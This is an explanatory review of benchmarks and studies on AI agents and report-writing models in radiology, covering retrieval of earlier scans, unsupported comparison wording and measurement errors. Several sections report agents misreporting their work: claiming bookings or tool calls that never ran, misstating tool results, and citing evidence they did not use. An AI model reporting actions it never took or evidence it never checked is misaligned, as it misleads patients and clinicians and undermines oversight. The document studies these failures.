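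On the full set of 126 tasks, the same ten agents made 1,260 attempts and gave 194 correct answers. Only 83 of these came from a valid workflow. In 55 of the remaining 111, the workflow first failed on the episode. The other 56 involved a prediction model that was too weak or didn't follow the required procedure.

The 55 episode failures appear to come from a single type of task, in which the agent chooses a label for a pattern in the patient's data. Agents chose the right label in 92% of attempts, but none of the attempts had a valid workflow. They may have been lucky, or the label may be the same whichever episodes they use; the checks can't distinguish the two. Guessing can succeed on some tasks, since the two models got 16% and 19% of the admission-level tasks right without seeing any patient data.

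The same thing could happen with scans. An agent that compares a new CT with the wrong earlier one may correctly report that a nodule is stable, because the nodule looks the same on both scans. The agent would pass a test that grades only the report, but the same mistake could produce a false finding in another patient's record.

Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult tasks from one health system's data and graded them by exact rules, such as a set way to choose between studies with the same timestamp, so the 5.8% is not an estimate of how hospital agents would perform. The strongest system they tested, GPT-5.6-Sol with the coding tool Codex, was not among the ten agents in the table. It got 54% of the answers right and 29% with a fully valid workflow.

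### Why RadOnc-Agent passes information on so reliably

Results were very different for a system from the Mayo Clinic in Arizona. In *RadOnc-Agent*, Jiang, Wei and colleagues (2026) connected a language model, GPT-5.2, to 26 functions used in radiotherapy, such as outlining organs on a CT and predicting the radiation dose. They wrote 200 scripted cases and ran each one three times. Whenever one function needed another's output, they checked whether the patient number and required data had arrived correctly. Both were correct in 2,507 of 2,550 hand-offs (98.3%). The system completed 579 of the 600 runs.

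Much of the difference from ClinLens comes from the task. RadOnc-Agent didn't have to find the right examination, because the script supplied images and facts at set points. Jiang and colleagues also tested it on 60 real patients, where it passed on the patient, treatment course and plan numbers correctly in 351 of 354 hand-offs. But they included only patients whose scans and plans they could reliably link, and used a fixed rule to choose between suitable follow-up scans. In ClinLens, the agent had to do this linking itself, and 83% of the attempts first failed at that step. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real radiotherapy data are spread over several systems, often with different patient numbers and timestamps, and that reliable linking needs manual review.

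RadOnc-Agent also relied more on its tools. It chose from fixed functions with defined inputs and outputs, while the agents in ClinLens wrote their own analysis code. Ordinary software kept track of the active patient and treatment plan, and checked the patient, course and plan numbers before every call. To test these checks, Jiang and colleagues inserted a wrong number in 360 test runs. No call with a wrong number went through with the checks on, but 343 did with them off, so the language model caught very few of the errors by itself. In a separate test without the stored information, correct hand-offs fell to 89.0% and completed executions to 84.0%.

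Finally, the two studies count different things as success. An attempt in ClinLens has to pass every gate, whereas the 98.3% is an average over single hand-offs, of which each execution had about four. RadOnc-Agent did somewhat worse on longer chains, completing 92.7% of the cases that covered the whole course of treatment, compared with 98.7% of those that went only from the treatment decision to planning. An execution counted as complete if every required function returned readable output, even if a value in it was wrong.

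A perfect hand-off score would not rule out the error in the invented case, because every step there receives exactly what the previous step produced. Jiang and colleagues could also compare each hand-off with a script, but a hospital has no script that lists every scan a patient has had.

The two results are compatible because an agent can pass information along reliably once someone has identified the right patient, episode and scan, and still be poor at finding them itself. In radiology, this is a good reason to have ordinary software, rather than the agent, link patient numbers and examinations as far as possible, and to send ambiguous matches to a person.

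### Searches that never took place

An agent can also report a search that it never ran. Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found this kind of fabrication in *PatientAgentBench*, which tested ten models as assistants that book appointments and request prescriptions for patients. Each model was tested on 1,200 simulated conversations, with 15 tools in a simulated clinic. Agents built on two Qwen models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3-235B, claimed to have completed tool calls they had never made. For example, Qwen3-Next-80B told patients it had booked an appointment or submitted a refill when no tool had run.

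Vatanparvar and colleagues don't give a separate rate for fabrication. Their workflow accuracy score, which also covers other faults, ranged from a 58% pass rate for Qwen3-Next-80B to 98% for the best models. The strongest Claude and GPT models rarely or never fabricated actions. But overall ability doesn't fully explain the pattern, because GPT-OSS-120B, one of the three weakest models, also rarely fabricated them. It offered a workaround when a tool couldn't do what the patient wanted.

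The stronger models sometimes made a less obvious error, misreporting what a tool had returned. Some Claude-based agents repeatedly told a patient that an appointment was on July 2 when the tool had booked it for July 3. A radiology agent with the same fault could search correctly and still cite the wrong earlier examination.

Fabricated tool use has also occurred in medical image work. *LAMMI-Pathology* (2026), which compares agents for analysing tissue samples, includes a breast cancer case study in which one agent simulated running a tool and wrote its answer from its own reasoning.

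A radiologist couldn't spot an invented search from the text of a draft alone. Vatanparvar and colleagues could tell real actions from invented ones because their graders saw the log of tool calls as well as the conversation. A hospital could automate a similar check by blocking any draft that mentions a search unless the log contains a matching query. This would catch an invented search, but the draft in the nodule case would pass because the agent did search, though under only one of the patient's two numbers.

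## Report-writing models that describe change without an earlier scan

A report-writing model can imply a comparison that never took place by using a word such as "new" or "stable". An agent that invents a search leaves a gap in its log of tool calls, but a report-writing model can make this error without claiming to have used a tool, so there is no such gap. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave a model a chest X-ray with no earlier images. The model's impression began with "New right lower lobe opacity" and went on to call the patient's enlarged heart "stable" and the position of a catheter "unchanged".

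In the nodule example, the comparison step produced the word "new" and the drafting step copied it. Here the drafting model adds the word itself, so "new" can appear even if no earlier step checked for change.

### How models learn to write "unchanged"

Developers train report-writing models on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. The radiologists often had older images for comparison, but the training pair may contain only the new one. In MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays, more than 76% of the training reports refer to earlier examinations. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite this figure from Vignav Ramesh and colleagues in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*.

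During training, the model predicts the report piece by piece. For each word, it incurs a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word the radiologist actually wrote. Suppose radiologists called the heart "unchanged" in 60 of 100 reports on similar-looking X-rays. Without the older images, the model can't work out which 60. If it gives "unchanged" a probability of *q* every time, its average penalty is

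−0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *q* = 0.6. Training therefore rewards the model for matching how often radiologists use the word, even when its input contains no evidence about change. If the software then always picks the most probable word, as it did in Kang and colleagues' experiments, it would write "unchanged" for all 100 patients.

It is hard to train a model only on patients with no earlier scan, because they are hard to identify. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RG4*, selected the MIMIC-CXR examinations that had a single image and no earlier examination in the collection. Of about 16,900 such reports in the training set, 39.9% still mentioned a comparison, as did 65.6% of the hundred or so in the test set. The radiologists presumably had scans that the collection lacks. A missing earlier scan in the training data can therefore mean either that none exists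 or that the collection doesn't include it, and the model learns from both kinds of case. An empty search result in a hospital is ambiguous in the same way.

### MAIRA-2 with its priors withheld

The most informative experiment used a Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports. In *MAIRA-2*, Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) gave the model the earlier image and its report, along with the "Comparison" section of the current report, where radiologists note which earlier examinations they consulted. When a text section was missing, the model received "N/A" instead.

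Bannur and colleagues then removed these inputs, either only at test time or during training as well, and tested each version on 2,181 MIMIC-CXR cases that had a prior. A separate language model, Llama3-70B, classified each draft by whether it mentioned a comparison. It was 96% to 98% accurate on samples of 100 reports from each of three datasets.

| Inputs during training | Inputs at test time | Drafts that mentioned a comparison |
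|---|---|---|
| Prior and Comparison section | Prior and Comparison section | 85.6% |
| Prior and Comparison section | Prior only | 71.2% |
| Prior and Comparison section | Comparison section only | 72.9% |
| Prior and Comparison section | Neither | 38.6% |
| Neither | Neither | 75.8% |

The model in the bottom row had never received a prior, yet it mentioned comparisons about as often as the radiologists did across the whole dataset (75%). Without a prior or a Comparison section, the rate should be close to zero. Training with priors roughly halved the rate, so the model trained this way had partly learned not to compare when those inputs were empty. But more than a third of its drafts still mentioned a comparison. One possible reason is that only 26.5% of MAIRA-2's training examples included a prior, so the model may have seen many reports that described change when no prior was supplied.

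When an agent fails to find an earlier scan, its report writer is in the same position as the model in the 38.6% row, which was trained with priors but run without them. The rest of the report may also get worse. MAIRA-2's score on 14 kinds of finding fell from 43.7 to 35.8 out of 100 when it lost both inputs, while the version trained without them scored 39.3.

Even with the earlier image and report, the model made comparisons much less often when the Comparison section was missing. Bannur and colleagues suggest that the model uses this section to decide whether to write about change, and needs the earlier study to describe the change correctly. This is a problem for an agent because radiologists write the Comparison section as part of the report. If the agent has to fill it in from its own search, an error in the search will make the section wrong too.

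These percentages count mentions of a comparison, not false findings. All the patients had an earlier scan, so some of the unsupported statements that the heart was "unchanged" must have been true by chance. The percentages also combine "unchanged" and "new", which have very different consequences when they describe a nodule.

### What clinical context did for structured reports

Kang and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on reports with fixed headings. They trained two versions of MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google. They trained one on single images alone. They also gave the other additional views, the reason for the scan, the imaging technique and up to two earlier studies, with separate instructions for cases with and without earlier studies. At test time, both versions received only the current image. The researchers then counted the reports that contained any of 33 words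 or phrases, such as "new", "stable" and "worsened".

| Part of the report | Trained without context | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 611 of 2,668 (22.9%) | 285 of 2,668 (10.7%) |
| Impression | 1,734 of 3,955 (43.8%) | 1,021 of 3,955 (25.8%) |

Providing context during training again removed about half of the unsupported language, this time from the findings, and somewhat less from the impression. The impression had the higher rate of unsupported language in both versions, which is unfortunate because the ordering doctor is most likely to act on that section.

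A word list is a crude way to detect these errors. It includes "prior" and "comparison", so it would count an accurate "no prior available for comparison" as an error, and it misses phrases such as "again seen" and "remains". The lower rates here therefore don't show that MedGemma was less prone to the error than MAIRA-2. Both experiments do suggest that a model needs training with real priors to learn when to leave comparisons out, and that this training alone doesn't eliminate unsupported comparisons.

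### How Harrison.Rad 1.5 compares two studies

A newer model, from July 2026, handles plain X-rays and mammograms but not CT. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), who work for the model's developer, Harrison.ai, say in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* that it automatically compares the current study with an earlier one, if one is available, when a radiologist opens the case. No regulator has cleared the model for clinical use.

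One example in the comparison is a patient with pneumonia on the second day of antibiotics. The model received both X-rays, labelled as current and prior, and an instruction to look for change. It correctly reported worsening in the right lung, more fluid around it and a new opacity in the left lung. Given the same images, Claude Opus 4.7 also described worsening on the right, but missed the large collection of fluid and reported two catheters that weren't there.

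Mall and colleagues acknowledge that subtle changes are harder to catch when the model looks at both studies in a single pass, such as a fracture that was invisible on the earlier X-ray but has since become visible. For such cases they describe an alternative in which the system reads each study independently and then compares the two readings. This design is sensible because a radiologist can check each reading against its own image. But they give no error rate for it, and their example doesn't test what the model writes when the earlier scan is missing.

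### Which remedies would help with the missed scan

If the search for an earlier scan returns nothing, an explicit "no prior supplied" input should lead the model to describe a "7 mm solid nodule" without calling it new. The nodule would then be in Lung-RADS category 3 instead of 4A. That is still one category too high, but the record would no longer contain a false statement about change.

However, the model may ignore the input. In one example from Bannur and colleagues, the study information stated that there was no comparison, but MAIRA-2's report still described the patient's aorta as "unchanged". The wording of the input also matters, because "no prior exists" would be another false finding if the search had missed an earlier scan, while "no prior supplied" would still be true.

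Developers can delete comparison words from all the training reports. Li and colleagues object that the model then permanently loses the ability to describe real change. They are right about blanket deletion, because the model would describe a nodule that had grown from 5 mm to 7 mm as just a "7 mm nodule", even with both scans available.

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by matching each training report to its inputs. They had a language model rewrite the reports, for up to three rounds, until a checking program found no content that the inputs couldn't support. Comparisons stayed in when the input included an earlier report. After this training, only 1.5% of the model's drafts from a single image contained unsupported content, compared with 55% to 92% for six earlier models. (This measure also counts mentions of past procedures, other views and conversations with doctors.)

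Standard benchmarks can hide such an improvement because the original reports are full of comparisons with earlier scans, and a model can gain points by guessing them. On a common measure of word overlap, Wang and colleagues' model scored 0.377 against the original reports, slightly below the 0.396 of an older model, R2GenGPT. Against the cleaned reports, it scored 0.498 and R2GenGPT scored 0.401.

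Li and colleagues intervene while the model writes, without changing its training data. They take pairs of reports on the same image, one with historical wording and one without, and measure how the model's internal activity differs between them. From these differences they calculate a direction that represents historical wording, and try to remove anything in it that represents disease. Software then shifts the model's internal state away from that wording as it writes, and can switch the correction off when an earlier scan is available. On MIMIC-CXR, this lowered a classifier's score for unsupported references to the past from 0.237 to 0.189. This reduction of about 20% is far too small to rely on the method alone.

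In the nodule example, none of these methods would be enough if they changed only the drafting model, because the comparison step would still pass on the status "new" and the classification step would still assign category 4A. The draft might omit the word "new" but still recommend the three-month follow-up that depends on it.

Software that reads scans independently and then compares them needs the "no comparison available" label suggested for the nodule example, so that it doesn't treat a missing scan as a clear one.

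The method can also produce a false "new" even when the search finds the older scan. Suppose the software detects a certain kind of nodule 90% of the time, and its misses on different scans are unrelated. When it reads the older scan, it would miss about one in ten of the stable nodules it detects today, and the comparison would call them new. Before accepting that result, the system would need to check the same spot on the older scan again.

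The table shows what each remedy would do if it worked perfectly and the earlier steps used the same information. In the right-hand column, the search returns the clear scan from 2022 but misses the 2024 scan that shows the nodule.

| Remedy | Search returns nothing | Search returns only the 2022 scan |
|---|---|---|
| "No prior supplied" input | "7 mm nodule" | "New 7 mm nodule" |
| Comparison words removed only when there is no prior | "7 mm nodule" | "New 7 mm nodule" |
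| Comparison words always removed | "7 mm nodule" | "7 mm nodule", but real growth also disappears |
| Independent reading, then comparison | "7 mm nodule" if the software marks the old scan as missing, otherwise "new" | "New 7 mm nodule" |

The first two remedies, and independent reading with a marker for missing scans, reduce the harm when an earlier scan exists but the search returns nothing. They can't recover the scan, and they don't help when the search is partial, because they depend on whether the model received an earlier scan, not on whether it received the right one.

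Ordinary software could detect a missing scan by comparing sources. For example, if the referral letter mentions a chest CT from October 2024 that the search didn't return, the software could hold the draft until someone explains the difference. Leaving this check to the report-writing model would be unwise, because when MAIRA-2 had the Comparison section but no earlier image or report, 72.9% of its drafts still mentioned a comparison.

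## MedFlowBench: measurements that look exact and rest on the wrong image

Even if the search finds the right earlier scan, the agent still has to locate the lesion on both scans, measure it and judge how it has changed. It can take exact measurements from the wrong place or the wrong image. Tests that give a model a few chosen pictures and grade its answer can't detect these errors.

*MedOpenClaw* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents software of the same name that lets a language model operate two image viewers, 3D Slicer for scans and QuPath for microscope slides of tissue. In 3D Slicer, the model can scroll, zoom, adjust the contrast and convert a point on the screen into a position in millimetres. It has up to 20 rounds per case, and the software logs every action. MedFlowBench, the set of test tasks that runs on this software, came out in March 2026, and a version from May added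 comparisons of old and current scans.

The agent gets the whole study rather than a selection of images. It must submit its answer with evidence, such as the position of a tumour, and a program checks the evidence against annotations the agent can't see.

### The Task and Strict scores

The Task score measures how often the answer is right. The Strict score counts an answer only if the required evidence is also right. The required evidence differs between the five collections, so Strict scores are not comparable across them.

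| Material | Cases | Answer | Evidence needed for Strict | Best Task | Best Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and current brain MRI | 139 | How the tumour responded to treatment | Up to six yes/no statements about the current scan | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Single brain MRI | 495 | Type of tumour | Three slice positions that pass through the tumour | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Lung PET/CT | 162 | Five facts, such as location and stage | Three slice positions and a point inside the tumour | 0.55 | 0.14 |
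| Breast tissue slides | 113 | One of seven diagnoses | A point in tissue of the right kind | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Lymph-node slides | 550 | Whether cancer is present, and how much | A point inside the tumour | 0.35 | 0.12 |

The first row is closest to the nodule example. The patients had glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and the agent had to choose one of four standard categories: complete response (no tumour left to see), partial response (the tumour has shrunk), stable disease or progressive disease. The software loaded and labelled both scans in advance, so the agent didn't have to find them. Even so, the best Task score was 0.37, compared with an average of 0.25 for picking a category at random.

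Two of the six yes/no statements are about whether the current scan shows a new lesion, one for lesions large enough to track by measurement and one for the rest. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the best scores on both, 0.40 and 0.30. Random guessing should do better on a yes/no question, so the program probably scored these statements mostly where a new lesion was present and the agents answered "no". Qwen3.5-35B scored zero on both, so it can't have earned any of its 0.18 Strict score, which tied for the best, by recognising a new lesion.

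### Right answers with wrong evidence

The best Task score and the best Strict score on the paired scans came from different models. Scaled to 100 comparisons, four of the models look like this:

| Model | Right category | Right category and right evidence | Right category, but some evidence wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 37 | 8 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 33 | 18 | 15 |
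| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 | 18 | 10 |

A doctor who reads only "partial response" cannot tell which column the case belongs in. Gemini gave the right category most often, but it got at least one supporting statement wrong in about four out of five of those cases. Claude Opus 4.7 was right less often, but its evidence was correct in nearly two thirds of the cases it got right. A hospital that chose between them on the Task score alone would pick the model with the less reliable evidence.

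The supporting statements matter even when the category is correct, because they also appear in the report. A report of "partial response, with a new lesion" could have the right category and still put a false finding in the record. Strict is a harsh measure, though, because one wrong statement out of six fails the whole case. The reference answers also come from a public dataset's labels rather than from a fresh review by doctors.

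The two scores do not always differ. On single brain MRIs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.73 on both, so when it named the right tumour type, it had almost always found the tumour too. A glioma is usually large, and there is only one scan to keep track of.

Allowing more tool calls helped Gemini find tumours but not compare two scans. When Shen and colleagues raised its limit from one call to 15, its Strict score rose from 0.35 to 0.71 on single brain MRIs but fell from 0.13 to 0.07 on paired scans. They also tested the models with a single sheet of small images instead of the viewer. GPT-5.5's Task score rose from 0.71 to 0.84 on single brain MRIs, which shows that the viewer hinders some tasks. Removing it did not fix poor comparisons, as the model's score on paired scans fell from 0.33 to 0.01.

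### How the agents arrived at wrong measurements

Because the software logs every action, Shen and colleagues could trace individual errors back to the step that caused them.

**Screen boxes that became diameters.** One patient had scans from weeks 40 and 55 of treatment, and the tumour had shrunk. The agent drew a rough box on the current scan, about a fifth of the view in width and height. It then drew a box with identical screen coordinates on the old scan, at a different slice. The software converted the centre of each box into a position in millimetres, and the agent went on to report these sizes:

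- old scan: 13.5 mm × 12.3 mm = 166 mm²
- current scan: 18.3 mm × 19.9 mm = 364 mm²

That is an increase of 119%, and the agent concluded that the disease was progressing. The arithmetic is correct, but the agent had never outlined the lesion or used a measuring procedure, and two identical boxes contain no information about growth. Any difference in their size in millimetres comes from one view being zoomed in further than the other. In the benchmark's standard setup, the two scans share a coordinate system. If these two did, the boxes were about 32 mm apart, more than the width of either supposed lesion.

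As in the nodule example, the exact figures would make the draft look more trustworthy. An oncologist who relied on them might stop a treatment that was working.

**An alignment applied to the wrong series.** An MRI examination contains several series of images that show different things. In this dataset, CT1 (an MRI series, despite its name) is taken after injecting a contrast agent that makes active tumour stand out. FLAIR mainly shows swelling and other fluid-rich tissue. Before comparing scans from two dates, software usually aligns them by calculating a shift and rotation that put the same anatomy in the same place. The review *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a poor alignment can change the verdict on whether a tumour has responded.

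For a patient with scans from weeks 112 and 152, the agent calculated one alignment for CT1 and another for FLAIR. It asked the software to apply the CT1 alignment to the CT1 images, but the software applied the FLAIR alignment, so both later series had the FLAIR alignment. The agent then overlaid the old and new FLAIR images, but wrote that the "registered CT1 volumes" supported its answer. It answered "stable disease", but the patient had a complete response.

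The agent's request was correct, so part of the fault lies in how the software resolved it. But the agent had also asked for a list of the alignments, and it carried on even though the list showed the mismatch. This error is hard to spot afterwards because the images exist, the alignment ran without an error message, and the report names the series a radiologist would want to see.

In a related case, the agent correctly aligned the CT1 images from two dates. It then reused that alignment for the FLAIR images, aligned the old FLAIR images to the old CT1 images, and compared two altered FLAIR series. Each step was reasonable by itself, but the combined steps no longer measured how the tumour had changed between the two dates, and the agent reported a partial response when the correct category was complete response.

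The third error involved a lung cancer patient and VISTA3D, a model that outlines structures on a CT when given a label such as "lung tumour". Its first outline was almost exactly right, with a centre less than 2 mm from the tumour's. The agent discarded it, scrolled to another part of the chest, clicked on a spot there and ran VISTA3D again with that spot as a hint.

VISTA3D outlined something there, centred about 3 mm from the click. The agent used the second outline as its evidence, although it was in the opposite lung, more than 21 cm from the tumour. The agent also got the stage, the lymph nodes and the type of cancer wrong, and only one of its five answers was correct.

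The second outline is weak confirmation, even though a specialised model produced it, because the agent had told the model where to look. The three checkpoints in the nodule example had the same weakness, since they relied on the search result they were supposed to check. The first outline was better evidence because it did not depend on the agent's guess. A program could easily detect a 21 cm disagreement between two outlines and stop the chain until a person has looked at both.

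### Ten runs of the same case

Shen and colleagues also had an agent repeat one alignment task ten times with the same scans and instructions. The agent was expected to calculate the alignment, apply it to the newer scan, and then overlay the two scans to check the result. Only three of the ten runs completed all three steps. Several runs skipped the overlay, some overlaid a scan that the agent had never aligned, and others kept selecting and inspecting images without finishing. The final pictures differed visibly from run to run.

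Ten repeats of an outlining task also varied. Some outlines covered large areas of healthy brain, and others covered a small, tumour-like area. Two runs produced no outline.

Three out of ten is a rough figure from one case, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. It still matters to anyone reading a benchmark score, because the agent normally runs only once per patient. Running it several times and comparing the results would reveal some of this instability, but not a missing earlier scan, because every run would start from the same search result.

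### When added tools helped

In the March version of the benchmark, giving GPT-5.4 a set of outlining tools made it slightly worse. Its score fell from 0.61 to 0.57 on brain MRI and from 0.32 to 0.27 on lung scans. The May results, with other models, are more mixed:

| Added tool | Material and score | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining tools | Paired brain MRI, Strict | 0.07 → 0.05 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.18 → 0.12 |
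| Alignment | Paired brain MRI, Strict | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.06 → 0.06 | 0.13 → 0.21 |
| VISTA3D | Lung PET/CT, point inside tumour | 0.26 → 0.50 | 0.21 → 0.48 | 0.01 → 0.36 |
| VISTA3D | Lung PET/CT, Strict | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.14 → 0.22 | 0.01 → 0.01 |

VISTA3D helped all three models find the tumour, and it needs the least input from the agent, only a label. The ordinary outlining and alignment tools need the right source images, a starting point or settings, and a check of the result. An agent that doesn't know where the lesion is can't give a good starting point, so the tool returns a precise outline of the wrong thing.

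Qwen's results show that an agent can fail to make full use of a good tool. With VISTA3D, it placed a point inside the tumour in 36% of cases, but its Strict score stayed at 0.01. Strict also requires three slice positions, which Qwen could have copied from the point's coordinates because they are on the same three axes. Most likely it reported slice positions that contradicted its own point, an error that a few lines of code would have caught.

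*ABRA* (Maksudov, Curran and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with ten models in a different viewer. When the agents had to find a lung nodule on a CT and outline it, their average scores ranged from 0 to 0.25, although nearly all their tool calls succeeded. When a simulated detector gave them the nodule's location, the scores rose to between 0.69 and 1. In another task, the agents had to compare an earlier and a later chest CT and mark each new lesion, the judgement at issue in the nodule example. Every model scored close to zero on that task.

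Maksudov and colleagues conclude that the agents operate the software well but interpret images poorly, while Shen and colleagues attribute much of the failure to how the agents operate the software. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because *ABRA* mainly counts a tool call as successful if it runs with sensible inputs, and the call that attached the wrong alignment also ran without an error. The box that became a diameter looks like a failure of vision, and the mix-up of CT1 and FLAIR looks like a failure to keep track of the images. A dedicated detector addresses the vision problem. The tracking problem needs software that checks which images a measurement came from, and *LesionAgent* (2026), a system for measuring tumours on CT, restricts its agent to a fixed set of tools and logs each use.

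### Results from newer models

The strongest models in the May results, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were current in spring 2026. Tests from the autumn cover somewhat different skills, but they suggest the trouble with outlining tools was partly temporary.

*nnInteractive Agent* (Isensee, Harsy and colleagues, October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-6.1-sol as operators of an outlining tool on 14 images with 51 targets, from organs and tumours to an ant's brain. The outlines were scored with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The agents averaged 0.81 and 0.84 when they had to find the targets themselves, and both reached 0.85 with a hint about the location. The averages varied by less than 0.01 over three repeats.

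The design of the tool probably contributed. An agent sees a preview of its first mark on each target before committing it. After every mark, the tool reports how the outline changed and warns of common problems. The agents looked at roughly 9 to 14 views per target. They were also fairly good at recognising their own weak results. Where an agent noted doubt, the average Dice score was about 0.7, compared with more than 0.9 elsewhere. A hospital could use such notes to decide which outlines a radiologist should check first.

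This is a large improvement on the erratic outlines in MedFlowBench, but both the models and the tool changed, so the results don't show which mattered more. The task was also easier in that each target was known to be in the image and there was no earlier scan to compare. Steady averages over 14 images can also hide larger swings on individual images. Scans remain a weak point for the same generation of models in a broader test, *HealthAgentBench* (2026). The strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 57.3% of the tasks and had persistent difficulty interpreting CT and MRI.

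A model trained for one part of the body can do much better at describing change. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million brain examinations. When given the old and current scans directly, it correctly answered 87.5% of questions about changes in the findings, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4. These were closed questions built from radiologists' reports, so the scores are not comparable with the 0.37 in MedFlowBench, but they do suggest that language models can compare two scans.

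Neuro-VL's estimates of tumour size were off by 7 to 9 mm on average, depending on the direction of measurement. Suppose a tumour is 20 mm across in both directions and a model overestimates each by 7 mm on the second scan only. The product of the diameters goes from 400 mm² to 729 mm², so a stable tumour appears to have grown by 82%. Errors of that size would also make the 1.5 mm growth threshold for lung nodules meaningless. Until models measure more accurately, a report writer should take sizes from measuring software with a verified outline, not from a language model's estimate.

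### Agents that look but don't correct

The errors above occur after the scan, but a comparison can also fail because the older scan was inadequate. If that scan cut off the top of the lungs, it would miss a nodule there, and a careless reader comparing it with a newer scan would call the nodule new. Someone at the scanner has to notice the gap and repeat the scan.

*MedImageOSWorld* (Long, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether agents could do this. The benchmark simulates the control screens of CT, MRI and ultrasound machines with digital patients. The agent works with screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. It plans the scan, looks at the resulting images and can adjust the settings and scan again. A program then checks whether the images cover the intended anatomy and separately records how much of the procedure the agent completed.

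On a scale of 0 to 100 that gives harder tasks more weight, GPT-6 Sol scored 34.5 for success and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34.1. The best of the eleven open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 25.0. Their scores for progress through the procedure were much higher, at 85.5, 83.4 and 74.5 respectively. An agent could select the right protocol, run the scan, review the images and close the study, and still have scanned the wrong area.

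In the kidney MRI tasks, agents opened the initial images in every episode. Yet in one task that required them to correct the coverage, the open-weight models changed the faulty setting in only 14% of episodes, and the change brought both kidneys fully into view in about 8% of episodes. In the CT tasks with a cut-off scan, every agent accepted the prompt to repeat the scan and then closed the study without correcting the range.

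The log in these tests records that the agent opened an image, but not how it interpreted the image. Hospital audit trails have the same limit, so an entry showing that an agent viewed the 2024 scan would not prove that it had compared the nodule across scans.

Some of the failures reflect strict scoring rules. In 12 kidney episodes, Claude Opus 5.5 got both kidneys into the picture by changing a setting other than the faulty one. The program failed all 12, though the images might have been usable for the patient. More worryingly, Claude altered the scan in all ten of the harder kidney episodes in which the original scan was already correct. Telling an agent to correct more often could therefore replace missed faults with new ones, unless it also gets better at recognising when a scan is adequate.

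## LesionAgent: checking the earlier scan before calling a lesion new

A lesion can go unnoticed on an earlier scan even when that scan is complete, correctly filed and open on the screen. If software then finds the lesion on the next scan, it may call the lesion new. In the nodule example, the search never retrieved the 2024 scan, so nobody later in the chain could look at it. In this case the earlier scan is available, so a check only has to make the agent look at the right spot on it.

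LesionAgent, a research system from November 2026, checks the earlier scan before calling a lesion new in cancer patients who have a CT every few months. Its developers, most of them at the German Cancer Research Center, compared it with a fixed pipeline that runs the same image-analysis models. Over 56 follow-up examinations, the pipeline wrongly reported cancer progression 33 times and the agent did so twice, according to *LesionAgent*.

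### What RECIST 1.1 requires

Both systems apply RECIST 1.1, the standard rules for judging whether tumours respond to treatment in a clinical trial. *New response evaluation criteria in solid tumours* (Eisenhauer, Therasse and colleagues, 2009) sets out these rules. At baseline, shortly before treatment starts, the radiologist picks up to five target lesions, with no more than two in any organ. Each must be at least 10 mm long on CT, or 15 mm across the short axis for a lymph node. The targets should be large, represent all the affected organs and be easy to measure the same way each time. The radiologist adds up their diameters and lists all other lesions as non-targets, which need no measurement.

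Each follow-up scan then falls into one of four categories:

| Category | Condition |
|---|---|
| Complete response | All lesions have disappeared, and any lymph nodes are back below 10 mm |
| Partial response | The sum of diameters is at least 30% below baseline |
| Progressive disease | The sum is at least 20% and at least 5 mm above its smallest value so far, or the non-targets are clearly worse, or there is a new lesion |
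| Stable disease | None of the above |

*The guidelines*, the official RECIST web page of the European cancer research organisation EORTC, gives an example in which the sum falls from 165 mm at baseline to 63 mm at week 8 and is 65 mm at week 16. The week 16 result is still a partial response. Growth is measured from the smallest sum, 63 mm, so this patient would reach progression at about 76 mm, less than half the baseline sum.

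A single new lesion overrides all of this. If the same patient had a new 10 mm lesion at week 16, the category would change from partial response to progressive disease, even though the target lesions had shrunk by 61%. RECIST sets no minimum size for a new lesion, but the lesion must be "unequivocal", meaning that neither a change in scanning technique nor a harmless cause explains it. If the radiologist is unsure, treatment can continue until the next scan. If that scan confirms the lesion, progression counts from the date it first appeared.

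In a trial, a finding of progression can end the patient's treatment. EORTC also notes that most trial protocols stop requiring tumour measurements after progression, so a false finding of progression can end the measurements that might have exposed the error. Eisenhauer and colleagues did not intend the rules to guide everyday treatment unless the oncologist decides they should.

Under one of the rules, a lesion counts as new if it is in a part of the body that nobody scanned at baseline, even if it was already there then. A patient whose first brain scan is taken after baseline and shows metastases therefore has progressive disease. A trial can use this convention as long as everyone applies it the same way. But if someone copied the word "new" from the trial form into a health record, the record would imply that the metastases had appeared since baseline, which nobody knows.

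### How a missed lesion becomes a new one

The pipeline in the comparison chains three models. VoxTell finds lesions that match a text description such as "liver metastasis", uniGradICON aligns the old scan with the new one, and LongiTrack outlines each known lesion again on the new scan. The pipeline accepts everything that VoxTell proposes. At follow-up VoxTell searches again, and the pipeline counts a finding as a new lesion if it is at least 10 mm long and at least 20 mm from every baseline finding.

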